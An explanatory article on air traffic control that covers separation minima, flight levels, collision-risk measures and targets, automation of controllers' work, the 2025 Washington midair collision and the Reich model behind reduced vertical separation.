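# Collision risk, throughput and flight levels in autonomous air traffic control

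## What does air traffic control keep apart, and why does that limit traffic?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft at safe distances from one another and keeps them moving. For airliners, a human controller or a small team looks after a block of airspace (a sector), watches its traffic on a surveillance display and tells pilots what heading, speed and altitude to fly. Engineers have proposed for decades to hand some or all of this job to computers. Drones and air taxis, the small passenger aircraft that several companies want to fly across cities, have made those proposals more pressing. Whether the controller is a person or a computer, keeping aircraft farther apart lowers the risk of collision but means that fewer aircraft fit in the same airspace.

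### Flight levels and separation minima

An altimeter is a pressure gauge with a scale in feet. Two crews who set theirs to different local pressures could read different altitudes while flying at the same height, so above a certain altitude every crew uses one standard setting, 29.92 inches of mercury. A flight level is an altitude on that common setting, in hundreds of feet: flight level 350, or FL 350, is 35,000 feet. The true height of FL 350 drifts with the weather, but it drifts for all the aircraft in the area together, and the gaps between levels survive. (Studies of air taxis use "level" more loosely, for one of a few stacked layers over a city.)

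In the United States, flight levels start at FL 180. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, sets out the rules for assigning them in *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* of its controllers' manual. Aircraft on instrument flight plans, which include practically all airliners, must stay 1,000 feet apart vertically up to FL 410 and 2,000 feet apart above that. Eastbound flights use odd levels, such as FL 330 and FL 350, and westbound flights use even ones.

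The horizontal minima vary more. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets 5 nautical miles for most en route traffic and 10 miles at or above FL 600. Around airports the minimum is commonly 3 miles, but with a single radar it rises to 5 once the aircraft are 40 miles or more from the antenna, because radar locates distant aircraft less precisely and the minimum has to cover the error. Wake turbulence, the rough air behind a large aircraft, can require more distance. For example, a small aircraft landing behind a "heavy" one needs 6 miles.

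Two aircraft need either vertical or horizontal separation at any given time, not both. If they are 1,000 feet apart in height, one may pass directly over the other. The horizontal minimum of 5 nautical miles is about 30,000 feet, so the protected space around an airliner is a very flat disc, and a change of level can replace a sideways shift thirty times as large.

### From a conflict to a collision

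For example, two airliners might be flying at FL 350, each at 450 knots, or 7.5 nautical miles a minute. One is heading north-east and the other south-east. Both directions count as eastbound, so both aircraft are correctly at an odd level. Their routes cross at a right angle, and although no one has made an error, both will reach the crossing in ten minutes. They are now 106 nautical miles apart.

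A controller or computer that projects the two tracks forward will nevertheless predict a breach of the 5-mile minimum, which is called a conflict. Whether a conflict is reported depends on how far ahead the forecast runs. A tool with a look-ahead time of eight minutes would not report this one for another minute and a half.

If nobody acts, the two aircraft close at 636 knots and collide where their paths cross. About 28 seconds before the collision, they come within 5 miles of each other. This is a loss of separation, which breaks a rule but harms nobody. Half a second before the collision, they come within 500 feet, which is a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Some studies count an NMAC only if the vertical gap is also small, often under 100 feet, so their totals are not directly comparable with totals that ignore height.

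Most losses of separation are much less serious, because the two aircraft usually don't reach the crossing at the same moment. With the same geometry, they lose separation if they reach the crossing within about 57 seconds of each other, but they pass within 500 feet only if they reach it within about one second of each other. So if arrival times were random and nobody intervened, roughly one loss of separation in sixty would become an NMAC. This ratio is only an illustration, because real traffic is not random and people do intervene. Still, losses of separation are far more common than NMACs, so a study that counts them needs a model to estimate the number of NMACs.

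### Three chances to prevent it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides the defences against collision into three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance.

Strategic deconfliction, the part of the first layer that matters most here, happens before take-off. A planner could avoid the conflict by filing one of the two flights at FL 330 or holding it at the gate for two minutes. But forecasts become less accurate with time, and a stronger headwind than expected can use up a two-minute margin long before the crossing. A planner could compensate by reserving much larger blocks of air and time for each flight, but that wastes airspace. Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA study of automated separation, that the middle layer exists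 as much for efficiency as for safety, since strategic planning alone could keep the risk acceptable if enough flights kept clear.

That middle layer is tactical deconfliction. For airliners, it is the job of the controller, who changes an aircraft's heading, speed or altitude some minutes ahead. Acting early allows a smaller turn. Ten minutes before the crossing, one of the two aircraft could restore the 5 miles by turning about 5 degrees. It would need to turn about 27 degrees two minutes before the crossing, and about 56 degrees one minute before. These angles assume an instant turn, which airliners cannot make. The drawback of acting early is that a ten-minute forecast is less certain than a two-minute one, so some of the conflicts that a controller resolves early would have disappeared without any action.

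The last layer is collision avoidance on board the aircraft. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and, in the last tens of seconds before a possible collision, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crews follow these instructions without waiting for a controller's permission. ICAO's operating concept, which Wing and colleagues quote, excludes collision avoidance when calculating how safe the separation layer is, so a designer may not reduce the separation minimum on the grounds that TCAS will prevent collisions when separation fails.

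### What the spacing costs

Throughput is the traffic actually handled per unit of time. Capacity is the most that an airspace could handle while meeting a stated limit on safety or workload. The simplest ceiling comes from one route at one level, with every aircraft at the same speed:

flights per hour = speed in knots ÷ spacing in nautical miles

When aircraft follow one another 5 miles apart at 450 knots, one passes every 40 seconds, or 90 an hour. Doubling the spacing to 10 miles halves the flow to 45 an hour, and neither a controller nor software can avoid that on a single track. A second flight level adds capacity, like a second lane on a road. The FAA's *Section 8. Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* lists "enhanced sector throughput" among the benefits of 1,000-foot vertical spacing between FL 290 and FL 410.

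Spacing limits traffic more tightly near the runway. At an approach speed of 140 knots, 3-mile spacing allows about 47 landings an hour and 2.5-mile spacing allows 56. The FAA permits 2.5 miles on the last 10 miles of an approach, under several conditions. One is that aircraft spend no more than 50 seconds on the runway on average, which is less than the 64 seconds between landings at that spacing. When a small aircraft follows a heavy one, the spacing is 6 miles, which reduces the rate to 23 landings an hour.

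Actual en route traffic is well below 90 aircraft an hour on a track. Aircraft fly at different speeds, so a faster one closes on the one ahead, and controllers add a buffer to avoid accidentally breaching the minimum. Routes also cross, and each crossing takes some of the controller's attention. Wing and colleagues list radio congestion and controller workload among the built-in limits of the present service, along with surveillance and communication technology. A sector can therefore reach capacity while most of its airspace is empty, and a smaller minimum would add little capacity unless a person or an automated system could also manage the extra aircraft.

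Gains in one place can also be lost in another, so the hourly flow on one route doesn't measure the flow through the whole system. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes simulations in which more direct routes shortened the cruise, but the aircraft then queued at the edge of the busy airspace around the airport. It also reports an analysis of real flights whose operators had all asked for the same favourable route, where the aircraft bunched up and slowed one another down.

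### How much of the job a computer does

"Automation" covers very different things in this field. The mildest form is software that advises traffic managers, who regulate how many flights enter an area but do not separate individual pairs of aircraft. The FAA's SMART is an example. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as helping managers anticipate congestion and weather disruption. An error in such a tool may cause delays or overload a sector, but a controller is still there to keep the aircraft separated.

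Other software proposes clearances, the instructions that a pilot must follow. For the two airliners at FL 350, it might suggest turning one of them by 6 degrees, which the controller would accept or reject. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that this is often not a good compromise, because checking a proposed solution may take the controller as much analysis as starting from scratch, or more. As the computer takes over more tasks, the controller also shifts towards monitoring, and people who rarely have to intervene do it badly when they must.

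The third possibility is that the computer issues the clearance itself. Idris, Dao and colleagues distinguish two forms of this in *A Framework for Assessment of Autonomy Challenges in Air Traffic Management*. Under supervisory control, the machine acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. Under machine control, it acts alone and involves a person only when it decides to. A safety case can rely on human intervention only under supervisory control, and only if the person can keep up.

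In the early 2000s, Heinz Erzberger and Russell Paielli of NASA's Ames Research Center proposed the Automated Airspace concept, an early design for a system that issues clearances itself, to remove the limit that controller workload puts on traffic. A computer on the ground would work out conflict-free trajectories and send them by data link to suitably equipped aircraft, without a controller approving each one. But controllers can't be relied on to catch the computer's mistakes when there is more traffic than they can follow. So the design includes a second, separate system, the Tactical Separation Assisted Flight Environment, which looks only for conflicts a few minutes away or less and sends its own avoiding instruction when it finds one. Controllers would still handle unequipped aircraft and unusual situations.

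The separate backup is appealing because it performs a small task, and engineers can check a small program more thoroughly than a large one. But it protects only against faults it does not share with the main system. If both take an aircraft's position from the same radar, a radar error gives both the wrong position.

De Rooij and colleagues favour dividing the work by flight instead, with the computer in full control of some aircraft and the human in full control of the rest. Eurocontrol's centre at Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe, has been developing a similar system that gives routine flights to the computer. In a small simulation with six working controllers, the participants came to find the arrangement acceptable, but almost all of them departed from the initial allocation. Six people are too few to settle much, and the researchers attribute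 part of the result to the limited abilities of their automation. Dividing work by flight also means that if the computer has one of the two airliners at FL 350 and a person has the other, somebody has to decide which one turns.

### Why the proposals centre on drones and air taxis

Airliners still depend on human controllers to keep them apart, and control rooms have less decision-making automation than cockpits. Controllers, not pilots, assign levels and headings to instrument flights. In the 1990s airlines pressed for "free flight", which would have moved much of that authority to pilots and dispatchers. In much of the airspace, pilots flying by visual rules already keep their own distance from other aircraft by looking out of the window.

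Neither arrangement suits an aircraft with nobody on board. It has no pilot to look out, and operators want a few remote pilots to supervise many aircraft at once, which weakens the assumption that a controller can always talk to the pilot of each. Idris and colleagues also expected urban air taxi traffic to reach volumes orders of magnitude above present use of US airspace, too many flights for people to control. The case for full automation depends heavily on that forecast, which was about an industry that barely existed. The argument about spacing depends on it less. Wing and colleagues argue that minima designed for airliners could allow too few flights in a city's airspace for an operator to make money.

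Drones already have parts of an automated system. Traffic management services for small drones compare flight plans and remove overlaps, mostly before departure, and "detect and avoid" equipment handles close encounters. The middle layer, the controller's job of keeping aircraft separated, is missing. Wing and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no US regulation gave operators a basis for relying on automation to do this. A proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight would require certification of the companies that supply the first layer, automated strategic deconfliction, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version was still under government review.

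For the missing layer, Wing and colleagues propose tying each operator's separation minimum to the proven performance of its equipment. Operators with better equipment would have a smaller minimum at the same collision risk, and when two aircraft with different minima met, the larger would apply to both. The acceptable risk could be higher for drones over an empty field than for air taxis full of passengers. The scheme cannot produce a minimum in miles or feet until regulators decide how much collision risk is acceptable, and whether to state it as an absolute rate (a target level of safety) or relative to what human controllers and pilots achieve now.

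## How is collision risk measured, and how much is accepted?

Mid-air collisions involving airliners are so rare that a system could become several times more dangerous and still go years without one. Regulators therefore cannot tell whether a system meets an acceptable collision rate by counting collisions alone. Analysts also count more frequent events that can precede a collision, and use models to estimate how many of them would end in one. Events closer to an accident are more relevant, but there is less data about them.

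### Five measures

| Measure | Event | Usual denominator | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A predicted loss of separation within the look-ahead time | Flight hour or flight | Forecast errors; how hard the conflict was to resolve |
| Loss of separation | Two aircraft closer than the minimum | Flight hour or flight | Whether they were converging, and how fast |
| Near mid-air collision | Two aircraft within about 500 feet | Flight hour, or encounter in tests of safety systems | Differences in the vertical limit |
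| Modelled collision | Two aircraft shapes overlapping in a model | Flight hour | Failures that the model leaves out |
| Fatal accident | An accident that kills at least one person | Flight hour en route; flight near airports | Any change in risk too small to show in a few events |

Conflicts are common but hard to count afterwards. In a chapter of *Risk Assessment in Air Traffic Management*, edited by Pérez Castán and Rodríguez Sanz (2020), Francisco Javier Saez Nieto points out that recordings of flown tracks contain almost no conflicts, because controllers and pilots have already resolved them. He proposes cutting each track into straight segments and projecting each segment forward, as if the aircraft had not gone on to turn or climb. Pairs of aircraft that would have lost separation count as conflicts. But without the flight plans, an analyst can't always tell whether an aircraft turned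 to avoid another one or because its route turned there.

Live warnings overcount too. Allendoerfer and colleagues analysed 607 conflict alerts from American control facilities in a 2007 study. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites the study in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) and gives an estimate that 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance. In airspace around airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of them, and no separation errors followed in those cases.

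A loss of separation is more clear-cut, but it depends on the minimum separation in force. Two aircraft 4 miles apart have lost separation under a 5-mile minimum but not under a 3-mile one, so changing the minimum can change the count even if every aircraft flies the same way. Official rankings of incidents are also usually based on how close the aircraft came, although two airliners a mile apart and flying away from each other are in much less danger than two a mile apart and closing head-on.

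A model's estimate of collision risk depends on how it represents aircraft. FAA/EUROCONTROL's *Separation Safety Modeling* (1998) describes the usual simplification, which is to treat one aircraft as a point and the other as a simple solid, such as a disc or a sphere, and calculate how often the point enters the solid. A reasonable radius for the solid is the average of the two wingspans. Some studies have used a sphere of 500 feet instead, although even a C-5 Galaxy, a very large military transport, has a wingspan of only 223 feet. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume, and therefore the estimated risk, by eight. Simulations that move aircraft in steps can also miss collisions. The two airliners in the earlier example close at 636 knots, or more than 1,000 feet a second, so with one-second steps they could pass through each other between two checks.

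The choice of denominator in a risk rate can mislead readers as much as the choice of event. A flight hour, or aircraft-hour, is one aircraft flying for one hour. A simulation of 50 aircraft that runs for an hour covers 50 flight hours, so its rate per simulated hour is 50 times its rate per flight hour. Near airports, the number of flights is a better denominator than flight hours, because a ten-hour flight and a one-hour flight each land once.

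Collision rates per year are easy to understand but don't show how much risk each traveller runs. FAA/EUROCONTROL compare three regions using 1995 traffic figures. If all three had the same chance of a collision per year, someone flying over the Tasman Sea would face about 189 times as much risk per hour as someone flying over Europe, because so few flights crossed the Tasman. Rates per flight hour avoid that problem, but if the hourly rate stays constant, collisions increase as traffic grows. The hourly rate is also unlikely to stay constant, since most analyses suggest that collisions rise roughly with the square of the number of aircraft in a region. On that basis, doubling traffic with nothing else changed would quadruple collisions per year and double collisions per flight hour.

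### The risk ratio

Designers use the risk ratio to measure how much a collision-avoidance system helps. It is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it makes an NMAC more likely.

Suppose that engineers simulate 100,000 encounters. Without the system, 1,000 of them end in an NMAC. With the system, 80 of those 1,000 still do, because it warned too late or chose the wrong manoeuvre. But the system also tells some aircraft to move when they would have passed safely, and 20 of these harmless encounters now become NMACs. The totals are:

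risk ratio = (80 unresolved + 20 induced) ÷ 1,000 = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10

Another system might leave 40 NMACs unresolved and induce 60 NMACs. Its risk ratio would also be 0.10, but most of its NMACs would involve aircraft that had been in no danger. Pilots and regulators have good reason to prefer the first system, so testers should report unresolved and induced NMACs separately.

The ratio also depends on which encounters the engineers simulate. If they had simulated only the 1,000 encounters that end in an NMAC without either system, they would have found ratios of 0.08 for the first system and 0.04 for the second, and concluded that the second was twice as good. Induced NMACs appear only if the test includes harmless encounters in realistic proportions.

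A risk ratio also leaves out how often encounters happen. If an operator uses a system with a ratio of 0.10 to justify twice as much traffic, and encounters quadruple, the number of NMACs falls to 40% of the old level, not 10%. A target for total risk therefore has to be an absolute rate.

### Where the target level of safety came from

The idea of a numerical target came from automatic landing. In the late 1950s, the British Air Registration Board had to decide whether airliners could land by autopilot in bad weather. According to FAA/EUROCONTROL, the Board studied nearly twenty landing accidents and found a rate of about one accident per million landings. It then required that the new equipment fail no more than once in ten million landings, and assumed that every failure would kill people. The Board knew that such an analysis was useful for comparing designs but of little use for deciding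 how safe flying should be in absolute terms.

In 1975, an ICAO panel compared the risk of flying with the ordinary risk of death. In the healiest age groups in Britain, six people died per ten million hours of life. Airliners had 10.5 fatal accidents per ten million flying hours between 1965 and 1973. These figures, along with others for factories, railways and roads, led to a proposed target of between one and six fatal accidents per ten million flying hours. The target covered all causes, so mid-air collisions could account for only part of it.

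ICAO currently allows 5×10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in en route airspace, or five per billion hours, in each of three dimensions: vertical, sideways and along the track. The total is 1.5×10⁻⁸, which is also the rate in FAA/EUROCONTROL's worked examples. That is 15% of the strictest all-cause allowance (one per ten million hours) and 2.5% of the loosest. Comparison with everyday risks can therefore justify the order of magnitude, but the exact figure depends on how officials chose to divide the allowance.

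At the target of 5×10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, 0.25 fatal accidents are expected over 50 million flight hours. A collision between two airliners counts as two fatal accidents, so the target corresponds to an average of one collision every 400 million hours. If a separation standard met the target exactly, about 88% of 50-million-hour periods would pass without a collision in the dimension it covers. If the risk were ten times the target, 29% still would. A period of that length without a collision is therefore weak evidence that a standard meets its target, and showing that it does requires a model or a very large number of simulated hours.

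### Was the target too strict?

Peter Brooker, a British analyst of air traffic safety, has argued that the target for radar-controlled airspace was over-cautious. The history gives this view some support, because the idea came from a landing rule that treated every failure as fatal and then required a tenfold improvement. Such caution has little downside when it means a better autopilot, but for separation it requires larger gaps between aircraft, which reduces traffic.

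Radar airspace also differs from the oceanic airspace for which analysts first built collision models. Over an ocean without radar, a navigation error can go unnoticed for a long time. Under radar, a controller can see a drifting aircraft and call the pilot. The remaining danger comes more from misunderstandings and mistakes, such as a clearance to the wrong level. An extra mile of spacing does little to prevent these, so a very strict limit on the risk from radar errors could reduce capacity without lowering the total risk much.

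The radar minima were not derived from any such target. FAA/EUROCONTROL trace the 3-mile rule to the 1940s, when the American air forces wanted to stop the blips of two aircraft from merging on the screen. One account describes the civil figure as a compromise between controllers, who suggested less, and pilots, who wanted more. An unpublished FAA staff study from the early 1970s found no rationale for the radar minima. This doesn't show that they are too large, but we can't tell from their good record how much of the spacing is necessary, because that record reflects the whole system of controllers, pilots and equipment.

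One reason to keep a strict target is that models leave out some sources of risk. If a calculation covers radar error but not controllers' mistakes, a low limit on the first leaves room for the second. Another reason is traffic growth. At a constant 1.5×10⁻⁸ per flight hour, FAA/EUROCONTROL calculate that the yearly chance of a collision over Europe rises from 1 in 23 in 1995 to 1 in 19 in 2000, because they expected more flying. The public also accepts much less risk from aviation than from many other activities. And if regulators relaxed the target by a factor of three, it would take decades of accident statistics to show whether the real risk had risen threefold or tenfold.

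Brooker's criticism is more convincing when applied to a target for one technical cause of collision than to the target for all causes combined. It is a reason to redistribute the allowed risk among causes, but less clearly a reason to accept more collisions overall.

Some industries, including nuclear power, use two risk limits instead of one. Risk above the upper limit is intolerable, and risk below the lower limit is negligible. Between the two, the operator must reduce risk until further reductions are impracticable or would cost grossly more than they are worth. FAA/EUROCONTROL reported in 1998 that Eurocontrol was studying this approach for mid-air collisions. Someone would still have to set both limits, but a system that just met the upper one would no longer count as safe enough if a cheap improvement was available.

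### From near misses to collisions

One rough way to estimate collision risk is to count NMACs, which are more common than collisions, and multiply by a fixed factor. Geometry gives a first estimate of that factor. Here an NMAC is defined as a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If passes are spread evenly over that space, two airliners with wingspans of 120 feet and heights of 40 feet come within 120 feet horizontally in 24% of cases and within 40 feet vertically in 40%. Both happen in about 10% of cases, so roughly one NMAC in ten would be a collision.

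The factor changes greatly with the type of aircraft. For two drones 5 feet wide and 1 foot high, the same calculation gives one in 10,000, so applying the airliner factor to drones would overestimate collisions a thousandfold. Counting drone NMACs with a much smaller radius would also change the factor.

The factor also changes with the airspace. Two airliners that cross at the same flight level are likely to be within a few tens of feet of each other in height, so the vertical dimension offers little protection and the factor moves towards one in four. If one of them is climbing through the other's level, they could be any height apart when they pass, and the factor falls back towards one in ten.

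The method of control matters because miss distances are not evenly distributed when someone is working to prevent collisions. A crew that sees another aircraft and passes 400 feet behind it adds to the NMAC count if the heights are close enough, but may never have been close to colliding. Two crews that pass at 400 feet without seeing each other avoid a collision only by luck. If software replaced the first kind of encounter with the second, the number of NMACs could fall while the number of collisions rose. A factor for converting NMACs to collisions that was measured under human control is therefore not a safe guide to automated control. The same applies to using a factor measured among airliners for air taxis.

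### The Washington collision of January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001. Both aircraft were under human control, but investigators found an unusually full record of earlier near misses, so the accident is a good test of what can be predicted from such records.

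The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on Helicopter Route 4, which had a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. Homendy puts the gap at about 75 feet for a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shore and an airliner on the correct glide path. The gap shrank if the helicopter flew farther west or the airliner flew lower. The permitted errors in a helicopter's altimeter system could add up to more than 100 feet, and the standards for pilots allowed them to deviate by another 100 feet either way. Of 523 flights on the northern part of the route, 260 went above its limit at some point. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and the helicopter's crew probably saw an altitude reading about 100 feet too low.

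The usual minimum between an airliner and a helicopter there was 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. It did not apply, because the helicopter's crew had twice said they could see the jet and had taken responsibility for avoiding it, an arrangement called visual separation. The Board concluded that the instructor pilot had probably been looking at a different aircraft. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so a helicopter could pass very close to an airliner without any loss of separation, and a safety review based on rule breaches would miss it.

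TCAS warned the jet's crew about 20 seconds before the collision but did not tell them to climb, because it suppresses that instruction below 900 feet during descent. In simulations of the accident, a newer system that could issue instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of an NMAC by more than 90%, a risk ratio below 0.1. A version for helicopters cut the risk by more than half. These figures cover only one encounter, in which the aircraft were already on course to collide. They don't account for any harm from extra instructions during ordinary landings, and the 900-foot limit exists partly to prevent unnecessary instructions. The Board therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether a lower limit was feasible before requiring one.

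#### What the earlier counts could predict

Several organisations held data on close encounters near the airport before the accident. Besides Homendy's figures, the radio station KBIA (2025) and AVweb's *NTSB Issues 'Urgent' Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic* reported counts that the Board released in March 2025.

| Event | Period | Average per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 390 | Homendy |
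| The same, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 2.2 | KBIA |
| Airplane within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018–February 2025 | 65.6 | Homendy |
| Airplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018–February 2025 | 5.6 | Homendy |
| TCAS instructions within 10 nautical miles of the airport | April 2023–March 2025 | 15 | Homendy |
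| TCAS instructions involving helicopters | 2011–2024 | 1 | AVweb |
| Pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020–October 2024 | 1.5 | Homendy |

The rates run from 1 to 390 a month, and the definitions explain much of the difference. An airliner 300 feet directly above a helicopter belongs in the 500-foot count but not in the 200-foot one. (The two averages for Routes 1 and 4 also imply about 62 months of data, although the stated period is 86 months long.)

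These numbers would have given little basis for forecasting the collision. There were 348 encounters within 500 feet and one collision, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one collision in 60 such encounters and one in 14,000. That range is probably biased upwards, because investigators examined this airport only after a collision had happened there.

Extrapolating from the distances does no better. There were 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, almost twelve times as many as within 500 feet. If the aircraft had been passing each other at random, halving the distance would have cut the count by a factor of about four. The steeper drop suggests that the route's low altitude and the pilots' own lookout kept most aircraft from coming very close. Extending the random pattern from 500 feet down to about 65 feet, the average of the jet's wingspan and the helicopter's rotor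 diameter, would give about six collisions over the period. Extending the steeper trend would give about a quarter of one. The forecasts differ by a factor of more than twenty, and the actual number lies between them.

The counts were much better at showing where the danger was. A map of the encounters showed several clusters, including one at the accident site. A military helicopter and a regional jet had already had a near miss in the same vicinity in 2013. Other clusters were north and south of the airport, where no collision occurred. The FAA could have used near-miss data to decide which places to examine first, though not to predict when a collision would happen.

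#### Traffic demand

The Board traced some of the danger to the pressure to handle more flights. Airlines bunched their flights around the hour. Potomac approach control, which feeds arriving aircraft to the tower, had agreed to leave 4 miles between landings, enough room for a departure in each gap. Homendy reports that the tower got less than 4 miles in about 40% of cases. Controllers often compensated by moving arrivals, including flight 5342, from runway 1 to runway 33, which took the aircraft across Route 4. Visual separation also let the tower handle more flights, because under the normal minima controllers would have had to hold helicopters and sometimes send airliners around for another approach.

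Approach control had asked for a lower arrival rate in 2023 but did not get it. Its manager told investigators that the request had not gone further up because it was "too political". Software for spacing out arrivals had been in place for at least ten years, but nobody had switched it on. The Board recommended limiting airline flights in each 30-minute period and reassessing the arrival rate. It did not calculate how much a given reduction in traffic would have lowered the collision risk.

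#### Unused data

AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reports that the Board's probable cause begins with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. The FAA had much of the evidence it needed to notice the danger. Its radar archive contained both the close encounters and the helicopters flying above their altitude limit, but the FAA had not used it to track either before the accident. Another FAA system automatically flagged 874 potentially risky events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them largely for rule compliance and classified none as an NMAC.

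The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and its brigade had received no near-miss reports about the area. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had no access to the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered a TCAS instruction in an airliner. Controllers at the tower did recognise the danger. They proposed moving or removing Route 4, and later proposed marking collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA rejected the hotspots, saying the term applied to movement on the ground.

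Homendy also reports that no standard definition existed of when two aircraft are too close, so nobody could readily compare Washington with other airports or track its risk over time. The Board asked the FAA to write an objective definition and publish a database of the encounters that meet it.

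## How did a collision-risk model set the spacing of flight levels?

By the 1980s, aviation authorities had agreed on a measure of collision risk for cruising airliners, and they used it to halve the vertical gap between flight levels from 2,000 to 1,000 feet. The 1,000-foot figure, already the minimum at lower altitudes, was an input to the calculation. ICAO's experts used it to work out how accurately aircraft would have to hold their height to keep the collision risk acceptable. Their work covered airliners and business jets with human pilots and human controllers.

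### From seven levels to thirteen

Altimeters are less accurate in thin air, so authorities doubled the vertical minimum above FL 290 in 1960. The rule became worldwide in 1966. According to ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), the choice of FL 290 was based more on how high the aircraft of the time could fly than on any measurement.

Fuel shortages in the mid-1970s made the wide spacing expensive, because a jet burns the least fuel near one particular altitude and often couldn't fly there. In 1982, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four European countries began to study whether 1,000 feet would be safe. An ICAO panel reviewed their results in December 1988 and concluded that 1,000-foot spacing was technically feasible, on condition that there was an equipment standard for every aircraft, new operating procedures and continuous monitoring.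 The North Atlantic became the first region to adopt the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), on 27 March 1997. Japan followed in its domestic airspace on 30 September 2005, and by 2012 ICAO described RVSM as in use worldwide.

*Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean* (Moek and Smeltink, 2005) lists the cruising levels before and after the change. Under the old rule, aircraft between FL 290 and FL 410 could use seven levels (290, 310, 330 and so on). RVSM added the six in between (300, 320 and so on up to 400), for a total of thirteen. This 86% increase in levels did not bring an equal increase in traffic, since runways and controllers' workload did not change.

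Authorities are now also considering 1,000-foot spacing above FL 410. According to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory* (2026), another ICAO panel found in initial assessments that this was technically feasible, but it would first require changes to aircraft systems and substantial certification work.

### The Reich model

Analysts estimate the collision risk with a model that the British researcher P. G. Reich developed in the 1960s for routes over the North Atlantic. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) includes a derivation of the model. The model represents each aircraft as a rectangular box with the length, wingspan and height of an average airliner. Two aircraft collide if their boxes overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically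 at the same moment.

Two aircraft flying towards each other on the same route at adjacent levels always overlap lengthwise for an instant as they pass. They collide head-on if they also overlap sideways at that instant and errors in height have eliminated the 1,000-foot gap between them. If a typical aircraft passes n others this way per flight hour, the rate of head-on collisions is n multiplied by the probability of sideways overlap (Py) and the probability of vertical overlap (Pz).

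The two aircraft could also drift into each other from the side, or from above, while they are alongside. To include these cases, analysts use a simple relation: the share of time in overlap equals the number of overlaps per hour multiplied by the length of each. For example, six overlaps an hour of one minute each add up to 10% of the time. Dividing a probability of overlap by the duration of one overlap therefore gives the rate at which new overlaps begin. Adding the sideways and vertical cases to the head-on one gives:

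N = Pz × Py × n × K

K = 1 + (L ÷ 2V) × (u ÷ W + w ÷ H)

N is the expected number of fatal accidents per flight hour. Each pass counts twice in n, once for each aircraft, so a collision counts as two accidents in N. Before Japan adopted RVSM, Amai and Nagaoka used the following values in *Airspace Safety Assessment for Implementation of the Japanese Domestic Reduced Vertical Separation*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
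|---|---|---|
| Pz | Probability that two aircraft assigned to levels 1,000 feet apart overlap vertically | 1.7×10⁻⁸ |
| Py | Probability that two aircraft on the same route overlap sideways | 0.091 |
| n | Aircraft passed at adjacent levels, per flight hour | 0.89 |
| L, W, H | Average length, wingspan and height of an aircraft | 221, 195 and 61 feet |
| V | Average speed | 480 knots |
| u | Average sideways speed of one aircraft relative to the other | 11.6 knots |
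| w | Average vertical speed of one aircraft relative to the other | 1.5 knots |

With these values K is 1.02. It is close to 1 because two aircraft that close at 960 knots are alongside for only about a quarter of a second, which leaves almost no time to drift together. The risk on shared routes is then:

N = 1.7×10⁻⁸ × 0.091 × 0.89 × 1.02 = 1.4×10⁻⁹

An aircraft passes another at an adjacent level about every 67 minutes. In one of every 11 passes, their horizontal positions overlap. In one of every 59 million of those overlaps, the two aircraft are at the same height instead of 1,000 feet apart.

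An overtaking pass is more dangerous than a head-on one. At a speed difference of 29 knots, the two aircraft are alongside for about nine seconds, and K rises to 1.64. Amai and Nagaoka therefore counted each overtaking pass as about 1.6 head-on passes and included both kinds in n. Crossing routes, which needed a separate formula, added only 0.13×10⁻⁹ to the risk, bringing the total to 1.5×10⁻⁹.

The inputs are not equally reliable. The passing frequency of 0.89 came from the worst month in a year of flight plans. The sideways overlap came from radar tracks on a single stretch of one route. For the vertical overlap, the most important number, Amai and Nagaoka assumed that the Japanese fleet would just meet ICAO's height-keeping requirement, because they had no data on how well the fleet held its height.

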